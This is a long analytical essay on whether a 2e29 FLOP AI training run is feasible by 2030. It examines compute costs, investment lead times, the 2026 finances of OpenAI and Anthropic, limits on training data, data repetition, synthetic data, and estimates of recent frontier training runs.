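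Some of Nesov's readers thought he had overestimated the cost of compute. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 per cent. Nesov replied that 60 per cent was about the maximum saving. An H100 system costs around $49,000 per chip, including about $34,000 for the server, so even if 90 per cent of the server's price were profit, removing it would save 62 per cent of the total. At 1.4-fold growth a year, that saving is equivalent to 2.8 of the 22 years.

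This is a fair answer about 2050. For a run due by 2030, though, the same saving would matter, because it would cut the system's cost from $360 billion to about $145 billion. But Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the rental price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

Another reader estimated from the supply side that, after investment slows, chip production might still grow 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold. Together, these would make compute grow 1.56-fold a year rather than 1.4-fold. Chip-makers would presumably lower their prices to keep their factories busy. That would soften the slowdown, but compute would still grow far more slowly than it does now.

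### Do investors wait for returns?

An Epoch AI essay on lead times reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. Investors could in principle pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, but the returns are deeply uncertain and a mistake would be extremely costly. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for a roughly tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next one. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer for this evidence each time.

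| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

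From these figures Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI estimates a five-year delay because the delays accumulate from one step to the next.

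A run of 2e29 FLOP does not need a trillion dollars' worth of equipment. On the unadjusted trend, OpenAI would have $100 billion worth by late 2027, more than two years before a nine-month run has to start, so it could fall well behind the trend and still have that much in time. It would not have $360 billion worth until mid-2029, less than a year before the run has to start. The model also describes a developer's total compute, and Epoch AI notes that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

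The essay gives reasons to doubt its own argument. With better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic value, investors might learn what they need to know before a model is on sale. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years would be typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government that wanted quick results could pay for speed. The essay also says a tenfold increase might add four months "instead of 8", which is hard to reconcile with its main estimate of a year.

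Since then, lead times have mostly turned out shorter than the essay assumed. It projected Meta's Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI now expects. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

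Investors have also committed money before seeing returns, at least in the case that Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed almost $50 billion of debt, much of it before revenue rose sharply in 2026. About $15 billion pays for data centres at five sites, and the other $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

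The lenders wanted protection, so Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is repaid last and pays 8.5 per cent. So investors took some direct risk on Anthropic, but about seven-eighths of the chip financing depends on a guarantee from a supplier that profits from the sale. Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW for several developers through 2028. That is about twice the power a nine-month run needs, but the plan depends on whether Broadcom and others can guarantee so much debt.

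The lead-time model has not yet been tested on projects that need new chip factories, which add the most waiting time. Recent projects still fall in the data-centre rows of the table. A factory that takes four to five years to build would already have to be under construction to supply chips for a run starting in spring 2030. If existing and planned factories can't make enough chips, investors can do little about it now.

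### Experiments, final runs and customers

A developer that has the chips will also have other uses for them. Before the final run that produces a released model, it tries out ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for which they could estimate both R&D compute spending and the cost of final runs. For the two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took R&D spending from stock-market prospectuses and calculated the cost of final runs from each model's training compute.

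| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain, and they measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Still, a company at the frontier has many research directions to test and nobody ahead of it to copy, and having more chips probably wouldn't change that by itself.

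Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D spending, they took about 5 per cent of the total.

A 2e29 run would need a larger share than that. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts of its power capacity imply around 7 million at the end of 2026. If that doubles every year, OpenAI will have about 66 million by spring 2030, and the run would use a sixth of them for nine months. If capacity grows only 1.4-fold a year, as after Nesov's slowdown, OpenAI will have about 21 million, and the run would use half. A company might plausibly commit a sixth of its capacity to a model it believed in, but committing half would mean cutting deeply into experiments or turning away customers.

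The allocation of chips is therefore a more serious objection than the price of the run. The developer would have to choose to use its chips for one very large model rather than for several smaller ones and the research needed to improve them. No physical or financial estimate can show that it will.

### Does the inference shortage hurt training or pay for it?

Customers' demand for computing has grown quickly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year was nearly $700 billion, and that this was still not enough to meet demand for compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) reported that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

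Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million if each request came with 128,000 tokens of context, as requests in long coding sessions may. By one estimate, demand would be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as reports suggest Apple's engineers or Meta's staff do. On these figures, there was plenty of capacity for short requests but possibly too little for long ones.

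The tenfold growth rate is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed, so they must have had enough capacity. Smaller and more efficient models probably account for much of the increase, though Epoch AI says it does not know the mix of models. For some work, supply has also grown faster than the estimate. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold.

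A shortage of compute raises the cost of training, because every chip used for training could instead earn money from customers. The clearest example is SpaceXAI, which agreed in 2026 to rent its older Colossus site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, leaving fewer chips for its own models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once Anthropic has the full capacity.

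Anthropic, by contrast, has devoted a growing share of its compute spending to training, research and internal use. That share was at least 66 per cent in the first half of 2026, up from about 52 per cent a year earlier, and the amount rose from $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent, down from as much as 44 per cent. This shift happened even though Anthropic told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, which should have been a strong reason to move chips from research to sales.

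Anthropic could do this because each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025. After paying the cost of serving customers, the company kept about 85 per cent of its revenue. The filing does not break out how much of the research compute went to final runs, and internal use includes Anthropic's own employees working with Claude. At OpenAI, the share of compute going to R&D fell between 2024 and 2025, but R&D spending grew from $5 billion to roughly $8 billion if it was half of the $16 billion that the press reported for 2025.

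On balance, the shortage probably makes the forecast more likely to come true. It moves chips from weaker developers to those with the most paying customers, and only one developer has to carry out a 2e29 FLOP run. The main risk is that the leading developers also start to find renting out chips or serving existing models more profitable than training. That would be more likely if new models stopped attracting new customers.

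### The developers' finances in late 2026

Spending has not plateaued yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Both rates exceed the 2.35-fold rise in system costs that Nesov thought would become unaffordable. He did not expect a slowdown this early, so these figures support his account of the boom but don't test his forecast that it will end.

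Revenue also grew faster than most people would have thought possible. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The total is slightly overstated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye wondered whether coding agents had caused a temporary spurt, as ChatGPT had in 2023.

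The autumn figures give that idea some support. OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, about where it had been two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below its internal target. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* links the shortfall largely to the weak reception of the company's latest model. Anthropic grew, but more slowly than in spring. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.56 billion, then rose 47 per cent in the third, to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

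Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, but the loss is weak evidence about its ability to pay for training. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme, without which the company would have made about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, because customers wanted more than it had. OpenAI is in a weaker position, losing much more than Anthropic on less revenue, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

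Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, almost all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion through the end of the decade, 15 times its annualised revenue, and says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Both can pay for the next year or so, but later payments depend on growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending.

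Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that the company's customers can leave at any time, but it must still pay its suppliers. These commitments are a serious risk for shareholders, but they make the computing capacity more certain. Anthropic can cancel its contracts with Google, which run to 2033, and Amazon, which run to 2036, only if the supplier breaks the terms. It can leave the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. A 2e29 run that used up $12 to 15 billion worth of equipment would fit into that budget fairly easily, while one at 2026 prices would take around half of it.

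Stock-market investors still support some AI developers. Anthropic went public in November in the largest public offering in history. Its shares dipped below the offer price but were 45 per cent above it in early December. OpenAI, however, had to reduce both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was asking for. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat, it will be less likely to attempt the training run, but Anthropic, Google and Meta will remain candidates.

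The limit that Nesov describes also applies to the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it, and they probably had 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two start at 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the total, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Cloud companies can pay for little of this increase from current earnings, since the capital spending of the five largest was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

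A developer could order the equipment for a 2e29 run before that limit takes effect. If construction takes two years, a developer that wants to start the run in April 2030 has to commit the money by about spring 2028. By then it will know whether revenue growth resumed in 2027 and how customers received at least one more generation of models.

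## Is there enough training data?

A 2e29 FLOP training run requires enough text as well as money and chips, and no supplier can produce more text to order. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this objection at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said it had peaked. But Low (2024) reports that he also thought existing data could take AI further.

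### How many tokens the run needs

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the approximation C = 6ND counts only the active parameters. A developer who uses k tokens per active parameter therefore needs a total of

D = √(k × C / 6)

Data therefore has to grow with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, data has to double every year, a 64-fold increase in six years. The supply of text grows far more slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web data at 3 per cent a year, and Epoch AI expected the indexed web to grow by 50 per cent between 2024 and 2030.

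At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 2e29 FLOP run would need about 820 trillion tokens. Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that this ratio is too low for the models developers train now. Meta found an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A study from January 2025 found that sparse models need more data per active parameter than dense ones: about three times as much when 1 in 8 parameters is active, and six times as much when 1 in 32 is. Multiplying 40 by these factors gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter, so a 2e29 FLOP run would need 2,000 trillion or 2,800 trillion tokens.

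The ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter combines a measurement on one company's dataset with a multiplier from a different study, and Nesov says only that it might be optimal. But Epoch AI's own 23-site example works out to a higher ratio, 500, for a training run a quarter of the size.

Missing the optimum makes a run less efficient but does not prevent it. In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, published estimates of both exponents are roughly a third. If they are exactly a third, the last two terms are equal at the optimum. A run that uses the same compute with f times fewer tokens and f times more parameters multiplies the error above E by

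(f^(1/3) + f^(−1/3)) / 2

At the optimum, this error falls with the sixth root of compute. Halving the data is therefore equivalent to losing about 15 per cent of the compute. With a quarter of the data, the equivalent loss is 46 per cent, and with an eighth it is 74 per cent.

### How much text there is

Alibaba's Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, two of the largest datasets that developers have disclosed. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens, but the supply available to developers could be as low as 100 trillion if they rely on ready-made collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion if they also get private data.

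Much of this text is of little use for training. Filtering for FineWeb, a large web dataset, removed about 85 per cent of the tokens. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, describe a stricter filter that keeps only 2.4 per cent of a raw web collection. They found that training on one pass over unfiltered text worked better than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and they expect a moderately strict filter to work best. If the indexed web reaches 750 trillion tokens by 2030 and developers discard 85 per cent, about 110 trillion will remain.

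The table shows how many times a model would have to go through each body of text to reach the totals above.

| Text | Tokens | Passes for 820 trillion | Passes for 2,800 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout's dataset | 40 trillion | 20 | 71 |
| Indexed web in 2030, after an 85% cut | 110 trillion | 7 | 25 |
| Common Crawl before 2023, unfiltered | 240 trillion | 3.4 | 12 |
| Indexed web in 2024, unfiltered | 500 trillion | 1.6 | 5.7 |

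Copyright could further reduce the supply of training data, though Epoch AI expects little effect on the total volume because individual authors rarely sue and large publishers often sell licences. Books and news reports, which are among the best sources, are the most exposed to copyright claims.

### What Epoch AI counted besides text

Epoch AI's range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens is much higher than these figures because it includes images, video and repeated passes over the same data. The internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI assumes a future model could encode each image or second of video in 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. Public audio might add another 50 to 100 trillion.

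To illustrate the top of the range, Epoch AI starts from 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, which makes 6 quadrillion tokens. It then assumes that the stock doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80 per cent and that the model makes ten passes over the rest:

6 quadrillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 quadrillion

Epoch AI rounds this to about 20 quadrillion tokens. The example assumes that ten passes over the data are worth ten times as much data. With a single pass, the total is 2.4 quadrillion tokens, which is plenty at 20 tokens per parameter but slightly too few at 240, even though every other assumption is generous.

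Counting images and video as a substitute for text is also speculative. Meta's Chameleon model uses 1,024 tokens for an image that Epoch AI counts as 22, so the token count depends heavily on the encoding and is a poor guide to how much a language model would learn. Epoch AI notes that little research has tested whether such data improves language ability. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one reader cites an objection by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that a model can assign a probability to each of some 65,000 possible next tokens but can't list every possible next frame of a video. Transcribing the speech in videos is safer because it yields ordinary text.

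### What repeated text is worth

The standard experiments on repeating training data date from 2023. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of that work, describes 400 training runs. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. Returns then fell rapidly, and at 40 passes repetition was worthless. Nesov takes the results to mean that about five passes do little harm and that up to 15 help somewhat. The largest runs processed 900 billion tokens, including repeats, and the largest models had 9 billion parameters. A 2e29 FLOP run at the Chinchilla ratio would process about 900 times as many tokens.

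Nesov expects text to run short well before 2e29 FLOP. At 240 tokens per parameter, a 4e27 FLOP run needs 400 trillion tokens, and five passes over a dataset like Llama 4 Scout's would supply half of that. A 5e28 FLOP run, which he thinks possible in 2028 or 2029, needs 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over 100 trillion. He doubts that many passes would work well, and expects developers to use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

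One reader thought even this was too optimistic, because very large datasets are already repetitive. Twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation may teach a model little more about it than ten do. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. As models become more capable, a text and its translation push the parameters in more similar directions, so the second text adds less. Kazdan and colleagues also compared about 190 million educational web documents and found that near-matches are much more common in collections of more than about 10 million than smaller samples suggest. Nesov replied that scaling laws already account for redundancy, since researchers fit them to real text. That is true at the dataset sizes they have tested, but the results of Kazdan and colleagues suggest that redundancy gets worse at larger sizes.

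Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly by calculating, for each run with repeated text, how much fresh text would give the same error in a single pass. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. With up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a fresh one after four or five passes. Five passes over a text are then worth about the same as one pass over three times as much fresh text.

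This agrees with the 2023 result, though it looks less favourable, because error falls so slowly with data that losing a good part of the value of repeated tokens barely changes it. By Chai and Xiong's formula, four passes at 20 tokens per parameter raise the error by only about 0.01 bits per byte of text.

Chai and Xiong also tested how the best number of passes over the training data changes with scale. When unique web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed at around four for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. This is evidence against the idea that larger datasets can be repeated fewer times. But when they kept the text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than four for one with 2 billion. Frontier developers are closer to the second case, because their models grow much faster than the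 web.

These results allow a rough estimate for a 2e29 FLOP run with 100 trillion tokens of good text, an eighth of the Chinchilla amount. With one pass over the text, the run would do only as well as a 5e28 FLOP run with plenty of data. Five passes would help about as much as 300 trillion tokens of new text, and the compute would allow 65 trillion parameters. By the scaling law above, it would then match a run of about 1e29 FLOP with plenty of data, so the shortage of text would have the same effect as losing about half of the compute. This estimate extends results from models with at most 2 billion parameters to one more than 30,000 times as large, so the true loss could be quite different.

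The estimate is for a dense model, and sparse models tolerate less repetition. Jha and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models with 80 million active parameters began to degrade at four passes over the data, compared with eight for dense models of the same active size. The degradation depends on total rather than active parameters. A very sparse model therefore needs more data and gains less from repeating it, which Nesov's argument leaves out. But the sparse models outperformed the dense ones at up to 16 passes and fell behind at 32. Developers probably don't have to give up sparse models, though they may have to choose less sparse ones than the 1-in-32 design.

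### Training methods for scarce text

Part of the damage from repeating data comes from using training settings meant for plentiful data. One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step and makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. Kim and colleagues limited models to 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay for their larger models was about 30 times the usual value. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, this combination would do as well as the standard method with 5.17 times as much data. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

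Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay removes about 70 per cent of the penalty for overfitting (learning the training text too closely). Past a certain point, they recommend training a larger model with fewer passes over the data. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes did better than a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven.

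In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found a smaller gain from training models on copies of the text with random words hidden, which was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. They found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, lost most of their advantage over ordinary models on scarce data once both kinds had strong weight decay. Earlier studies had reported that this advantage was large.

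A fivefold gain in data efficiency would cut the requirement from 820 trillion tokens to about 160 trillion, not far above the 110 trillion that might remain after filtering. These methods use more compute on each token, and a 2e29 run on 100 trillion tokens would have plenty, 64 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. But the fivefold figure assumes unlimited compute, and Kim and colleagues' main experiments used 500,000 times less text than such a run. Developers will probably get some of this gain, but nobody has publicly tested how much of it remains at frontier scale.

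### Synthetic data

AI models can also write new training text. Meta used such synthetic data for Llama 3.1 where good human examples are scarce or expensive, such as for long documents and the use of software tools. Epoch AI's argument for synthetic data is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer can have a model write many programs or mathematical solutions, test them automatically and keep only the correct ones. Most other writing can't be tested automatically, so another model has to judge its quality. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that this might work in many fields but called the evidence mixed.

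Good synthetic text takes a lot of compute to produce. Running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of the cost of training. Suppose the model that writes the text had a tenth of the new model's training compute, and so has about N/√10 parameters. To write text good enough for a stronger model, it has to reason step by step, which Epoch AI assumes makes each token ten times as expensive. The cost of writing D tokens is

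2 × (N/√10) × 10 × D ≈ 6.3 × N × D

Generating the synthetic text would take about as much compute as the 6ND needed for training, so a run that used only synthetic text would need twice the compute. A developer with 2e29 FLOP for both would have about 1e29 left for training, which is roughly as useful as spending the full 2e29 on five passes over human text. Generation can start well before the run and use chips at scattered sites, since they don't have to exchange updates, but those chips could otherwise serve customers.

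Model collapse is the best-known risk of training on synthetic data. A *Nature* paper by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto found that models trained repeatedly on AI output lose the original range of the data within a few generations, according to 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the models produce nonsense. The risk is much smaller if developers keep the human text and discard wrong answers, but they need a way to recognise which answers are wrong. Elon Musk thinks synthetic data is the only way to supplement human text, but he also said it is hard to know whether a model has made an answer up, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*.

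Lack of variety is a less dramatic problem, but it may matter more for a very large run. Kazdan and colleagues repeated their comparison on 44 million synthetic documents, and near-matches became unexpectedly common in collections a tenth of the size. A large synthetic dataset may therefore be much less useful than its token count suggests, unless developers can make it more varied.

### What has happened since Sutskever's talk

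The largest disclosed datasets more than doubled within months of the talk, from about 15 trillion tokens to 40 trillion, so developers had not yet used all the text they could get. The shortage has since become more visible. Jha and colleagues describe repeating data as standard practice. Developers have also put more compute into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which needs little new text. AI-written pages are spreading across the web, which makes it harder to collect fresh human writing.

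More companies now sell data made for training. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports that investors value one of them, Snorkel AI, at more than $3.5 billion, three times as much as a year earlier. Snorkel's experts set the standards, programs generate examples from a small number of real cases, and AI models add more under supervision. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that the Chinese government also plans to build national AI datasets by 2028, and that only 1.3 per cent of web content is in Chinese.

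Sutskever's claim has held up fairly well so far if "as we know it" means a single pass over ever more human text. Pretraining has continued, but with more repeated data. Purpose-made data is unlikely to supply the missing tokens for a 2e29 run, because its value comes from expert work on small amounts of material. For example, experts labelled 3,200 patient records by hand for one of Snorkel's medical projects. Most of the 820 trillion tokens would have to come from repeated web text, synthetic text, or images and video.

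## How large are training runs now, and where do the rival forecasts put them in 2030?

The largest training runs of 2026 used about 1e27 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of the 2e29 that Epoch AI forecast for 2030. Nearly all the compute totals since GPT-4 are outside estimates. Meta published the size, data and chip count of Llama 3.1 405B, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reveal much less. Outsiders therefore start from the number of chips and guess how long and how efficiently the chips ran. Estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two or three.

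### GPT-4.5 and Grok

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both came out in February 2025. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov assumes that each developer trained its model on about 100,000 H100s for three and a half months. He puts the compute for each run at about 3e26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2e26 FLOP.

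Many people took GPT-4.5's weak reception as a sign that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. tmychow checked this against eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so the differences between them should mostly come from compute. tmychow then extended their trend to ten times GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4.5's benchmark results, and the model matched or beat those predictions. Better methods may explain part of that performance, since OpenAI could also use about two years of advances made after GPT-4.

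OpenAI's main problem seems to have been competition. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

xAI's Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5e26 FLOP, and in September 2026 its website still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. "Known" matters here, because Epoch AI can only list runs for which it has an estimate.

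### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-number generation of GPT up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have used about 2e27 FLOP and GPT-6 about 2e29. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5.

People who already thought scaling was over took this as confirmation. According to the blog post *GPT-5*, people in Washington quickly decided that the model was a failure and that AI would not improve much further. The post argues that they misread a badly managed launch. GPT-5's reasoning versions were the best models in their classes, and use of OpenAI's models rose after the release.

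Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to newer training methods that improved models for less money than additional pretraining. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, and a model trained this way could match one with about ten times as much pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

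OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 1e27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Using about half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he told Transformer.

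Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, points to another constraint, the memory of the machines that serve the model to customers. To produce text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and an H100 takes 20 milliseconds to read its full memory. Nesov calculates that a service running at up to 80 tokens a second can spread a model over at most two eight-chip H100 servers, which limits the model to about 1.3 trillion parameters, even at 4 bits each. He estimates that the best model to train with 2e26 FLOP would have 4.2 trillion parameters. So in 2024 developers could train larger models than they could serve at a reasonable speed. Two racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips raise the limit to 27 trillion parameters, but GPT-4.5 came out before OpenAI had those racks.

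All of these explanations imply that the critics were partly right, because in 2025 a dollar spent on more pretraining bought less improvement than a dollar spent on reinforcement learning. But they also imply that the lull would be temporary. Compute for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon cost as much as pretraining and no longer be a cheap substitute, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

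### The largest runs of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company said the model's training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the GPUs were Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 GPUs were due to come online for what comes next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). These disclosures are enough to show that Epoch AI's prediction was right.

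*AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times count of 18 quintillion calculations to train GPT-1 and nearly an octillion, fifty million times as many, to train GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure is about 9e26 FLOP and appears to be the only published total for a leading model released since August 2026.

The chip count gives a similar answer. Each Blackwell GPU has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s. If 100,000 of them ran for three months (7.9e6 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, they completed

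1e5 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 8e26 FLOP

The total would be 1.6e27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. Only part of this was pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* refers to large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Greg Brockman said that much of the model's compute went into safety and alignment. You's expectation that no pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP before 2027 may still prove right on these figures.

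Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3e27 FLOP to train. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably that large, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly was too. His estimate assumes that a leading developer had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and used 300 MW of it, enough for 200,000 H100s, for three months of pretraining. It shows what the companies could have done, but there is little direct evidence about either model. His guess about GPT-5.5 also conflicts with the New York Times figure, because if GPT-5.5 took 1.3e27 FLOP and Astra was OpenAI's largest run, Astra must have taken more than 9e26.

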